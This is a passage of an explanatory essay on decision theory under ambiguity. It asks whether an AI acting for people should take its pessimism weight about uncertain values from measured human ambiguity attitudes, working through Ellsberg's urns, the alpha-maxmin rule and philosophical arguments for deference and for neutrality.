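# Should an AI's pessimism about uncertain values be set by measured human attitudes to ambiguity?

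## Ambiguity and the weight an AI gives to the worst case

Decision theorists use *risk* for choices in which a person knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as with a fair coin, and *ambiguity* for choices in which the person does not know or trust them. Many people dislike ambiguity. They choose a bet with known odds over a similar bet with unknown odds, a preference economists have studied since the early 1960s.

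An AI that acts for people may face ambiguity about what those people value. Suppose it is considering several accounts of their values, and an action looks excellent under most of them and terrible under one. The AI could average over the accounts by their probabilities, avoid the worst case no matter what else it gives up, or give the worst case a weight somewhere between those two policies. Since people's attitude to ambiguity can be measured, one natural idea is to give the AI the same attitude. To judge that idea, we need some familiarity with the choice that first exposed the attitude, and with a formula that contains the weight.

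### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described the choice now named after him. There are two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn has exactly 50 of each. The unknown urn could have any mixture, from no red balls to 100. You name a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if the colour matches.

Most people do not care which colour they bet on, in either urn. They do care about the urn. For a bet on red they would rather draw from the known urn, and for a bet on black they would also rather draw from the known urn. Each preference looks harmless, but no single set of probabilities can produce both:

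1. Let *p* be the probability the bettor gives to red in the unknown urn. Every ball is red or black, so black has probability 1 − *p*.
2. Red has probability ½ in the known urn. A bettor who prefers that urn for red must think *p* is less than ½.
3. Black also has probability ½ in the known urn. A bettor who prefers that urn for black must think 1 − *p* is less than ½, which makes *p* greater than ½.

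The contradiction arises only when someone prefers the same urn for both colours. *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who prefers the known urn only for red may simply suspect the organisers of leaving out the red balls. Someone with that suspicion should be eager to bet on black from the unknown urn, but the typical bettor isn't. A minority prefer the unknown urn for both colours, which leads to the same contradiction in the opposite direction.

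Ellsberg was challenging the axioms for rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage had set out in 1954. Anyone who obeys the axioms acts as though they had a definite probability for every event and maximised expected utility. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two actions not depend on outcomes they share. People with the typical urn preferences break either that principle or the requirement of a complete, consistent ranking of actions. Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, largely from economists and statisticians. Some obeyed the axioms, but others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, kept their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms and thinking it over.

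The preference can also be strong enough to outweigh slightly worse odds. Ellsberg reported that many people still chose the known urn when it held 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones. Letting them first draw a small sample from the unknown urn, such as two red balls and two black, reduced their reluctance to choose it only slightly.

On his account, the urns differ in the quality of the information behind the odds. Ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of that information. A bettor can weigh all the evidence about the unknown urn, settle on fifty-fifty, and still have little confidence in the estimate. The bettor can't express that low confidence by adjusting the probabilities, because any evidence that favoured one colour would already have changed them.

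### From urns to values

A *principal* is a person or body on whose behalf an AI acts, such as a user, a company or a town council. A *value hypothesis* is a possible account of what the principals value, complete enough to score every action the AI could take. For example, an AI might plan building work for a housing cooperative. One hypothesis is that the members want as many new flats as possible, and another is that they would be heartbroken to lose the old orchard where the flats would stand.

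The AI can put probabilities on these hypotheses, but it may have good reason to distrust them, of the kinds Ellsberg listed. The information may be scarce, because the members have never faced a choice like this one. It may be unreliable, because people answer questionnaires carelessly or give the answer that sounds public-spirited. It may conflict, as when members praise the orchard but never visit it, or when half of them want it and half don't. Ellsberg noted that ambiguity can stay high despite plenty of information if its relevance is doubtful or the evidence disagrees. An AI with a million logged messages might know exactly how its principals like their emails worded but almost nothing about how much they value trees.

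The AI can still assign a probability, as Ellsberg's bettors could by asking themselves whether the experimenter had rigged the urn, and how. But other probabilities would have been about as reasonable. If an AI gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9, slightly different modelling assumptions might have led it to 0.8 or 0.97, and it may have no firm ground for preferring one figure to the others.

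Applying Ellsberg's idea to values still extends it beyond urns. His own examples of ambiguity were the results of research and development, the performance of a new President and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, all of which somebody eventually observes. We may never observe whether a value hypothesis is true. Value hypotheses also have to be put on a common scale, so that 100 points under one means as much as 100 points under another, a problem that doesn't arise for urns with dollar prizes.

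### The scoring rule

One formula covers the policies at issue. It gives each action a value V, and the AI chooses the action with the highest:

**V = (1 − δ) × expected value + δ × [α × worst + (1 − α) × best]**

The expected value is the average of the action's scores across the value hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. "Worst" and "best" are the action's lowest and highest scores under any hypothesis the AI regards as possible. *Perceived ambiguity* (δ) is the share of the evaluation that the AI takes away from the expected value because it does not trust its probabilities. The *pessimism weight* (α) is the fraction of that share that goes to the worst case, and the rest goes to the best.

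| δ | α | What the AI maximises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | expected value |
| 1 | 1 | the worst case alone (maximin) |
| 1 | between 0 and 1 | a mix of worst and best, ignoring probabilities |
| between 0 and 1 | 1 | a mix of expected value and worst case |

The rule reproduces the typical choices in the two-urn problem if the "worst case" is the worst hypothesis about the urn rather than the worst payoff. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so a rule based only on the best and worst payoffs would treat all the bets alike. Ellsberg made this objection to the older rules, using a similar set of bets. Count the prize as 100 points. A bet on red from the known urn is worth 50 under the only possible hypothesis. A bet on red from the unknown urn is worth anything from 0 to 100, depending on the mixture, with 50 as the natural estimate, so V is 50 + 100δ × (½ − α). This is less than 50 if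 δ is above zero and α is above ½, and the same is true for a bet on black.

For an AI, a hypothesis about values plays the role of a possible mixture of balls in an urn. An action's score under each hypothesis already averages over ordinary chance, such as the weather during building work, and the AI applies extra caution only to its uncertainty about values.

In the urn formula, an α of ½ gives exactly the expected value, but it is neutral there only because the urn is symmetrical. When the expected value is near one end of the range, an α of ½ pulls the evaluation towards the middle. The dependable way to get neutrality is to set δ to zero.

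### Where the rule comes from

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist, proposed the mix of worst and best cases in February 1951, in a three-page note for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, recounts this history. Hurwicz meant the mix for situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, which amounts to δ = 1. His weight applied to the best case, the reverse of the convention here, and authors still differ on whether α is the weight on the best case or the worst.

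Later that year he gave an argument for considering only an option's best and worst scores. With three possible states of the world, an option can be written as its three scores. The argument assumes that it makes no difference which state carries which score, and that merging two states makes no difference when neither option distinguishes between them. The options (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0) each give the first two states the same score, so those states can be merged, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These are the same scores in a different order, so the agent must be indifferent between the original options, even though one has two good states and the other has only one. Any option that scores 0, 10 and something in between is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (10, 10, 0), so it ties with both, and the middle score has no effect.

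Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, give a tidier version of the result (2011 is the date of the online edition; Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote it decades earlier). The result has a serious drawback. Most people would say that (0, 10, 10) beats (0, 0, 10), since it is never worse and sometimes better, but the M-Phi post shows that adding this strict preference to the assumptions produces a contradiction. The formula above avoids this problem as long as δ is below 1 and every hypothesis has some probability, because a better score under a hypothesis between the worst and best cases then raises the expected value, and therefore V.

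Ellsberg's 1961 rule reintroduced the best estimate. It scores an action by ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value on any reasonable estimate), where ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate. In the symbols used here, ρ is 1 − δ and α is 1. His example is a third urn, holding 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, with a prize worth 6 points. A bet on red is worth 2. A bet on black is also worth 2 on the best estimate, but its lowest value is 0, so it scores only 0.5 when ρ is ¼. If the bettor then sees a sample that raises ρ to ¾, the score rises to 1.5. The bettor need not expect the worst at any stage. Ellsberg called this attitude conservatism and reserved the word pessimism for people who do expect the worst.

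That rule fixes α at 1, so it cannot describe the minority who prefer the unknown urn. Ellsberg added the best case, with a Hurwicz weight, in his 1962 doctoral thesis, which was not published until 2001. The result is essentially the formula above.

*Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2004) separates the ambiguity a person perceives, which it represents by a set of probability distributions, from the person's attitude to that ambiguity. It also gives axioms for the *α-maxmin* family, in which a person scores an action by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values over such a set. The separation matters for any plan to copy human caution, since two people can avoid the same bet for different reasons. One may see more ambiguity in it, while the other may have a more negative attitude to ambiguity.

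The exact two-parameter form used here comes from Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*, who describe it as the simplest extension of expected utility that allows for both optimism and pessimism. In an earlier working paper, Chateauneuf, Grant and Eichberger (2003) put a weight γ on the worst case and λ on the best, leaving 1 − γ − λ for the expected value. Perceived ambiguity δ is then γ + λ, and the pessimism weight α is γ/(γ + λ). It makes little sense to speak of a person's α without some guarantee that it is unique, and they proved that the two weights and the underlying probabilities are unique if the person treats at least three separate events as possible.

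### A worked example

In the cooperative example, the AI gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that members mainly want housing and 0.1 to the hypothesis that they treasure the orchard. Action A, which builds the flats on the orchard, scores +100 under the first hypothesis and −100 under the second. Action B, which puts a smaller block on the car park, scores 40 under both.

The expected value of A is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and that of B is 40, so an AI that maximises expected value builds on the orchard. An AI that follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, −100 for A and 40 for B, and builds on the car park.

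Now set δ at 0.4. B still scores 40, since its worst, best and average are the same. For A:

V = 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × [α × (−100) + (1 − α) × 100] = 88 − 80α

This is 88 at α = 0, 40 at α = 0.60, and 8 at α = 1, so the AI chooses A when α is below 0.60 and B when it is above. The value of δ is realistic, because Dimmock and colleagues estimated 0.40 for a representative sample of Americans. They also estimated an α of 0.56, which would leave A narrowly ahead. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) also found best-fitting values of α just above one half, in a laboratory experiment whose subjects differed widely in how they handled uncertainty.

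The same numbers can also be read as a range of probabilities. With δ at 0.4, the AI keeps 60% of its original estimate and lets the other 40% of the probability go to any hypothesis. The probability of the orchard hypothesis could then be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.46, which puts the expected value of A between 88 and 8. The pessimism weight, α, sets the point in that range that the AI uses. At the switching point of α = 0.60, the AI acts as though the orchard hypothesis had a probability of 0.30, three times its original estimate.

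The switching point also depends on perceived ambiguity. If δ is 1, the switch comes at α = 0.30, and if δ is below about 0.22, A still ranks first even under complete pessimism. The list of hypotheses matters too, because the worst case the AI counts as possible receives the weight δ × α however improbable it is. At the switching point this weight is 0.24, added to the weight the hypothesis gets from its probability, and it would still be 0.24 if the AI gave the orchard hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance.

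In the example, the scores come from the value hypotheses and the probabilities come from evidence about the members, but nothing so far determines α. When α is near 0.60, a small change in it decides whether the orchard survives. One option is to measure how the principals themselves treat bets with unknown odds and have the AI treat doubt about their values in the same way. Another is to be neutral, on the grounds that the probabilities already account for the bad hypothesis and that counting it again is a mistake. In the formula, this means setting δ to zero, so that α is no longer needed. The remaining option is to derive the weight from the situation, regardless of how people treat bets with unknown odds. The AI would then be more cautious where an error would do more harm or where its evidence about the principals' values is less reliable.

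## The case for copying the principals' attitude

Suppose the housing cooperative had hired a human manager instead of an AI. She has the same doubts about the orchard and can't reach the members before the builders need an answer, so she has to decide how much the bad possibility should count. The members might reasonably expect her to be about as cautious as they are, rather than as cautious as she happens to feel or as a textbook recommends, since it is their land and their orchard. The case for copying human attitudes into an AI starts from this expectation.

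Philosophers have worked out the reasons for copying the principals' attitude mostly in the case of risk. Some of those reasons apply fully to ambiguity, and others only partly.

### Choosing for someone else

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2023) asks what attitude to risk people should adopt when they choose for somebody else. Her example is a patient with a life-threatening condition and a choice of two treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years, and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The second treatment's average loss is 1.8 years, so someone who cares only about averages chooses it, while a more cautious person accepts the certain loss. If both choices are reasonable, a doctor who knows the odds and how the patient values each year of life still doesn't know which treatment to give.

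Thoma distinguishes three views of what the doctor should do:

- On the *deferential* view, the doctor should adopt the patient's own attitude to risk, or a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.
- On the *permissive* view, the doctor may adopt any rationally acceptable attitude, including the doctor's own.
- On the *required* view, there is one right attitude for choosing on behalf of others, such as strict neutrality, whatever the patient or the doctor prefers.

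Copying the principals' pessimism weight is the deferential view applied to an AI. Insisting on neutrality is a version of the required view.

The same question arises when the odds are ambiguous. Suppose the doctor doesn't trust the 10% figure and thinks the chance could be anything from 5% to 15%. The expected loss from the gamble is then between 0.9 and 2.7 years. A patient who puts a weight of α on the worst end of that range, and the rest on the best end, counts the gamble as a loss of 0.9 + 1.8α years, which exceeds two years when α is above about 0.61. Two patients who agree about the evidence and the value of a year could still want different treatments because their α differs.

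Ordinary behaviour doesn't settle which view is right. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose on those people's behalf. When choosing for someone else, they were more cautious in some settings and bolder in others. So people don't seem to follow a strong norm of deference, although there may be one that they fail to meet.

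Thoma also discusses the philosopher Luc Bovens's defence of the permissive view. Bovens thinks a person may choose more cautiously for others than for themselves, because the chooser has to live with being responsible if things go badly. This defence is hard to apply to an AI, unless the responsibility belongs to its developers.

Thoma suggests that the duty of deference is stronger when a proxy makes a choice the person would otherwise have made, and weaker when a policy-maker decides something that was never any one person's decision. An AI that books a user's flights is a proxy in this sense, while one that plans a town's flood defences is closer to a policy-maker.

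### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) start from Thoma's three views. Their report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, is about AI agents that act with little supervision. They expect the design choices to cluster around two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user, as an executor represents the person who wrote the will. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means of getting good results.

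| | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the attitude to risk | the user, through calibration | the developer, perhaps with a menu |
| Why the attitude matters | users care about it in itself | it helps to produce good outcomes |
| How users keep control | the AI's attitude matches theirs | they choose among tools with different attitudes |
| How users can predict the AI | they know themselves | they see the tool's track record |

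They model the tool on the menu of funds in a workplace pension. In an example they take from the brokerage Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss during that period was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. Savers can choose sensibly from figures like these without a theory of how cautious to be.

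Such a record would be much harder to publish for pessimism about values. A fund's returns are public, but no one may ever establish which hypothesis about the members' values was true. Users can complain when an AI misjudges their values, but complaints would rarely reveal the good options that a cautious AI passed up. This weakens the tool model here and makes the proxy model look better by comparison.

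Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven possible designs, ranging from an AI that tries to predict what its user would do in every circumstance to one with a single attitude fixed by its developer. One of the intermediate designs copies the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable, much as a self-driving car should not learn to cut across lanes because its owner does. The best version of the case for copying allows such limits, because it requires only that the principals' attitude be the normal starting point.

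They mention ambiguity aversion as one reason for disliking uncertain prospects, but focus on people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes of gambles with known odds. They don't defend copying attitudes to ambiguity, so we have to check whether their arguments also apply to α.

### Reasonable disagreement about the worst case

Copying the principals' attitude makes sense only if people can reasonably differ in how much weight they give the worst case. If there were a single correct weight, an AI should use it, and measuring attitudes would be pointless. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explores what follows from such differences when donors want only to do as much good as they can. She uses the α-maxmin rule for ambiguity, with α as the weight on the best case, whereas in the numbers below α is the weight on the worst case.

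One of her examples resembles an AI's uncertainty about values. A donor has $200 to give to two charities, one that lengthens lives without improving them and one that improves lives without lengthening them. The donor isn't sure whether length or quality of life contributes more to a person's well-being. Suppose each $100 does 2 units of good if it goes to the charity that serves whichever matters more, and 1 unit if it goes to the other. The donor thinks the probability that length matters more could be 0.25 or 0.75.

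Giving everything to either charity then has an expected value of 2.5 or 3.5 units, depending on which probability is right. Splitting the money produces exactly 3 units either way. A donor with an α of 0.75 scores either single charity at 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 2.75 and prefers to split. A donor with an α of 0.25 scores a single charity at 3.25 and prefers to give to just one. At an α of 0.5, all three options tie.

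It is hard to identify a factual mistake that either donor has made. If neither has made one, nobody can justify overriding a principal's weight as correcting an error. But this conclusion depends on neither donor being mistaken. Buchak has argued at length that rational people may weigh good and bad outcomes differently under risk. She is more guarded about ambiguity, and says she chose the α-maxmin rule because philosophers know it best. She also leaves open whether donors should use their own attitudes, those of the people they are helping, or some objective standard.

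Buchak's analysis also shows that a developer can't substitute attitudes to risk for attitudes to ambiguity, even though researchers have measured the former far more often in studies of AI agents. She compares programmes with the same expected benefit, including one that reliably does 1 unit of good and one that lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm. If the second programme is known to lower that probability by one percentage point, a risk-averse donor prefers it because it helps in the worst outcomes. Now suppose it could lower the probability by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points. Its expected benefit is then between 0.5 and 1.5 units, and a donor who is neutral about risk but has an α of 0.75 values it at only 0.75 units, so that donor prefers the reliable programme. Caution about risk and caution about ambiguity can therefore favour opposite choices, and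 an AI that copied only the first could badly misrepresent someone who has both.

### Paternalism

Doctors are supposed to respect their patients' views about which outcomes are better, even when they would choose differently for themselves. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that the usual reasons for this also apply to patients' attitudes to risk. One reason is autonomy. A doctor who must choose for a patient can still respect the patient's right to decide by approximating the choice the patient would make, which depends partly on the patient's attitude to risk. The other reason is beneficence, the duty to do what is good for the patient. Getting what they prefer may be part of what makes patients' lives go well, or their preferences may be good evidence of what does. Either way, Makins sees no reason to count preferences about outcomes and ignore preferences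 about risks.

The autonomy argument extends easily to ambiguity. If the aim is to approximate what a patient would choose, anything that affects the choice is relevant, including a dislike of unknown odds. The beneficence argument also extends if getting what we prefer is itself good for us, but it is weaker if our preferences are only evidence of what is good for us. People usually know better than their doctors what pain or boredom is like for them, but it isn't obvious that they have special insight into how to handle untrustworthy probabilities.

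Uncertainty about values creates a bigger problem. A doctor and patient are usually unsure about the same thing, such as which disease the patient has. The AI in the orchard example is unsure what the members want, but the members may know. A member choosing in the AI's place wouldn't need to weigh the worst hypothesis, because she would remember how she feels about the orchard. The aim of approximating her choice is therefore a reason to ask her, but it doesn't determine a value for α.

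The deferential view can survive this only by appealing to a different preference, namely how the member wants to be treated by someone who may have misunderstood her. For example, one person asks a friend to book her a holiday and says "surprise me", while another says "anything, as long as there are no boats". The second is telling her friend to give a lot of weight to the worst case. If the AI can't ask any more questions before it acts, ignoring such an instruction is paternalistic. But a preference about being misunderstood is different from a preference about coloured balls, so measuring people's attitudes to coloured balls is useful only if it predicts how they want to be treated when they may have been misunderstood.

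### Predictability and faithful representation

Suppose an AI assistant writes emails and makes appointments in its user's name, perhaps without telling anyone that it is an AI. If it gambles where the user would have played safe, other people will form a false picture of the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference to the user's attitude is most plausible in cases like this, because a representative has to act as the client would, as well as get results. They add that a user can share responsibility for what an AI does when it matches their attitude, but may rightly disown an action far bolder or more timid than anything they would have done.

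This argument applies to ambiguity without much change. An AI that negotiates with builders for the cooperative will often have to commit before it is sure what the members want, and the builders will treat its boldness or timidity as the cooperative's. The argument is weaker when nobody outside sees the decision, as when an AI sorts a user's files.

The AI's choice of orchard plan depends on its perceived ambiguity, δ, and its list of hypotheses, as well as on α. Copying the members' α would therefore make the AI predictable to them only if it also told them its δ and its hypotheses.

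### Is the attitude a value or a strategy?

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a cautious person whose financial adviser secretly bets her retirement savings on something very risky. The bet pays off, and she ends up with slightly more money than a safe investment would have produced. They ask whether she has lost anything she values. She hasn't if caution is only her strategy for having enough money, but she has if she also minds having her savings put at risk.

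Thoma thinks the case for deference depends largely on whether people value avoiding risk for itself or are cautious only as a strategy for achieving other goals. If they value it for itself, any reason to respect their other values applies to it as well, but if caution is only a strategy, someone who pursues the same goals by another reasonable strategy is still serving them. Deference could then still be defended on grounds of autonomy, but Thoma doubts that argument here. If a shopper always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, handing her the right-hand one does not wrong her. A cautious person may also be happy to have a bolder agent.

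Philosophers disagree about which account is right. Buchak treats these attitudes as ways of pursuing goals. She notes that Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson instead treat both risk and ambiguity as part of what people care about in the outcome. Thoma allows that real people may have both sorts of attitude, which would be hard to tell apart in practice.

The strategy account seems more natural for an AI's uncertainty about values. A bettor at Ellsberg's unknown urn may feel uneasy while waiting for the draw, but the members of the cooperative normally wouldn't, because the uncertainty is the AI's and they may never hear of it. Suppose the AI builds on the orchard and everyone is delighted with the flats. Some members might still object that it had no business gambling with the orchard, and they would have lost something they value, but the rest would have no complaint.

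Makins argues that doctors should defer to the attitudes patients endorse on reflection. He describes one patient who always plays safe and wishes he didn't, and another who habitually takes risks and thinks herself foolhardy. A doctor who copied either patient's habit would be doing something the patient doesn't want. This defence of deference works even if caution is only a strategy, because people can want their choices made in a certain way as a means to an end.

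This is the most defensible form of the case for copying, but it requires more measurement, because a set of bets doesn't show whether people approve of the way they choose. Ellsberg gave some of his subjects a chance to reconsider, and a developer who took Makins's advice would have to do something similar with values. For instance, the developer could show the members that an AI using their measured α would send the diggers into the orchard, and ask whether they still wanted an AI to use it.

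### A precedent in climate economics

Economists have already put a laboratory measure of ambiguity aversion into a model that evaluates policy for the whole world. In *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013) studied uncertainty about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. They had 20 probability distributions for it and no objective way to choose between them, so they weighted all 20 equally.

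Instead of α, they used a *smooth* rule. It takes the expected utility of a policy under each distribution, applies a curved function to each, averages the results, and then applies the inverse function to the average. The curve makes losses count for more than equal gains. Suppose a policy has an expected utility of 100 under one distribution and 25 under another. The plain average is 62.5. With the square root as the curved function, the roots are 10 and 5, their average is 7.5, and the policy is worth 7.5² = 56.25. The coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion sets how curved the function is. It is 0 for someone neutral to ambiguity and ½ for the square root.

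Millner and colleagues based their coefficient on earlier work by Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger, who had fitted the rule to published experimental results and found values from 5 to 10 plausible. Millner's group used 10 as their main case. They then used DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, to compare business as usual with a policy of holding carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level.

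The effect of ambiguity aversion depended on how much harm severe warming was assumed to do. With damages reaching 25% of world output at 5°C and a discount rate on future welfare of 0.1% a year, the policy's benefit, measured as a permanent increase in consumption, rose from about 20% under neutrality to about 45% with the coefficient at 10. With DICE's own, milder damages of 6.5% of output at 5°C, ambiguity aversion made almost no difference.

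This shows that a planner's model can use a human attitude, and that the attitude can matter a great deal, but it is weaker support for the idea that the model should use one. Another team calibrated the number from laboratory bets, and the main case used the top of the range. The modellers also tested other values, as is usual with an uncertain input, and their calculations don't depend on the claim that the public is entitled to have its attitude copied.

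The scores that an AI gives to actions may also have no natural zero, in which case a coefficient estimated from money bets would have no definite meaning for them. With a coefficient of 10, the policy worth 100 or 25 has a value of about 27, close to the worst case. If every score rises by 1,000 points, the policy is worth 1,100 or 1,025, and its value under the rule is about 1,056, close to the average of 1,062.5. Most of the pessimism has gone, although the gap between the two scores hasn't changed. The pessimism weight α doesn't have this problem, because when it is used, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking of actions.

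Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, took their probabilities from interviews with climate scientists about a possible collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, but they tried a range of values for ambiguity aversion without settling on one. In their analysis, the pattern of disagreement among the experts had the most influence on how far an ambiguity-averse planner should cut emissions. The experts disagreed less about a cooler world than a hotter one, so cutting emissions also reduced the ambiguity. The main precedent for copying a measured attitude is therefore the 2013 paper, and even there it is a modelling assumption.

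### How an AI could acquire the attitude

An AI that calculates V explicitly needs only a number for α. Other systems would have to learn their attitude to ambiguity from examples or instructions, and researchers have tried several ways to teach them attitudes to risk like this.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goals from their actions. Early versions generally assumed that people care only about average results, so they could mistake a cautious driver for one who enjoys driving slowly. In 2017 Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues introduced a risk-sensitive version that infers a driver's goals and caution together, and can represent drivers ranging from neutral to highly cautious. Their measures of caution take the worst average over a set of probability distributions, and a more cautious driver has a larger set. This is the same calculation as α-maxmin with α fixed at 1,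 so the method can't distinguish someone who perceives a lot of ambiguity from someone who reacts strongly to a little.

Language models also made it possible to learn people's attitudes from their own written descriptions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared this method with learning from choices. Their 267 American subjects each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Real money depended on the results. For each subject, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the 13 choices and another copy only the instructions. Each copy then predicted the subject's choices in 13 new pairs.

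The AI that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the one that read the instructions. As few as two past choices were as useful as the written instructions. The problem seems to be how the instructions were written, because instructions written by an AI for the same task worked about as well as the choices. However, learning from choices was more accurate for only about half the subjects. The instructions were more accurate for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest.

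These results are more encouraging about how quickly an AI can learn people's attitudes than about how accurately. A few minutes of choices capture most of what this method can learn, but the AI still gets about one choice in four wrong, compared with one in two for guessing. Its predictions were also worse for people who often broke the rules of expected utility, for example by preferring a sure prize to a likely larger one, then switching when the chances of both shrank in proportion. A neutral AI would misrepresent these people's attitudes, so the method is least accurate for some of the people who could benefit most from it.

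The subjects also did no better than chance when they had to pick which AI would represent them better. This suggests that letting users choose how an AI learns from them won't ensure a good match, though it doesn't show that the subjects misunderstood their own attitudes.

Once a developer has a target attitude, they can train a model to adopt it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investments described by their average return and variability, such as 5% with a standard deviation of 10% or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They summarised a model's risk aversion as a single number, then fine-tuned an open model towards several preset values of that number. Its choices matched the targets closely. In models without this training, irrelevant details such as the order of the options could shift the strength of a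 preference. This matters most when two options are nearly tied, as they are in the orchard example at the average American α.

All the lotteries and investments in these two experiments had stated odds or a stated spread, so the experiments dealt only with risk. To give a model a chosen value of α, a developer would need training examples in which the probabilities are missing or doubtful, and would need to vary the amount of doubt separately from the stakes. Otherwise the model could learn caution about large losses without learning any attitude to ambiguity.

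## The case for neutrality: is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Before training an AI to share its principals' ambiguity aversion, or dislike of unknown odds, a developer should ask whether that aversion is a mistake. Some decision theorists think it is. If they are right, the AI should serve what its principals value without copying how they handle unknown odds, just as an accountant doesn't repeat a client's arithmetic errors in the client's tax return. The AI should then be neutral towards ambiguity, with δ set to zero.

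A neutral AI can still be cautious. In the orchard example, it builds on the orchard when losing the trees would score −100. It would choose the car park if losing them scored below −500, because a 10% chance of such a loss outweighs the benefit of the extra flats. Advocates of neutrality want caution to come from how bad the scores say an outcome would be, rather than from a separate penalty for poor information.

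### The sure-thing principle

The classic argument for neutrality rests on Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones puts under pressure. Consider four bets on a single draw:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $10 | $0 | $10 |
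| Black or yellow | $0 | $10 | $10 |

The typical bettor prefers "red" to "black", because there are certainly 30 red balls and may be no black ones. The same bettor prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

In each of these comparisons, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. Someone who obeys the sure-thing principle therefore ignores the yellow column, which leaves the same choice both times between $10 on red and $10 on black. Anyone who prefers red in one comparison should prefer it in the other.

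Much of the principle's appeal comes from imagining what you would do if you learned more. Suppose you would bet on red if you learned that the ball wasn't yellow, and wouldn't care which bet you held if you learned that it was. Then you seem to have no reason to wait for the news before betting on red. A defender of the typical choices can reply that the yellow balls matter because the bettor knows how many black and yellow balls there are in total, but not how many there are of each. Adding yellow to a bet on black therefore removes the ambiguity, while adding it to a bet on red creates some.

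### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that people who break the principle end up doing things most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding free information. In their example, which uses the same kind of urn, a bettor thinks any mixture of black and yellow is possible and judges every bet by its worst case (α = 1). She can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow".

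1. "Black or yellow" wins with 60 balls out of 90 whatever the mixture, so it is worth $6.67. "Red or yellow" might win with only 30, so it is worth $3.33 at worst. She plans to take "black or yellow".
2. Someone now offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins $10 either way. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black.
3. Suppose she accepts and learns that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn has 60 black balls, the chance of red is now 30 in 90, and if it has none, red is certain. The worst case for red is therefore one in three. The worst case for black is zero, so she bets on red.
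4. She can foresee all this. Accepting the offer amounts to holding "red or yellow", worth $3.33, while refusing it lets her keep "black or yellow", worth $6.67. She would pay up to $3.33 not to be told.

The size of the payment depends on how averse she is to ambiguity. If she has the average American values, an α of 0.56 and a δ of 0.40, and her best estimate is an even split of black and yellow, she still switches to red after the news. But she would pay only about 16 cents to avoid the news, so if the behaviour is irrational, it costs the typical person little.

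She could avoid the switch by resolving to follow her original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this is absurd in a different way. In their example, the bettor can pay $3 in advance to improve her winnings if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on red or black. Her best plan is to pay and then bet on black. If the improvement had cost too much, her best plan would have been to keep her money and bet on red. So when she learns that the ball isn't yellow, her choice of colour depends on money she has already spent. Under a rule by the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, she follows the plan because she disregards every mixture in which black has a probability below one in six, although nothing she has learned excludes those mixtures.

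Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect a thoughtful person who sees these consequences to be embarrassed by the urn choices and to give them up.

### Information and commitment

The economist Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that embarrassment is a fair test of rationality, but only if the person making the choices feels it. If she has seen where her preferences lead and still holds them, he argues, a theorist who is embarrassed by them and calls them irrational is only reporting his own taste.

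His title refers to three things that a theory of choice can't fully combine:

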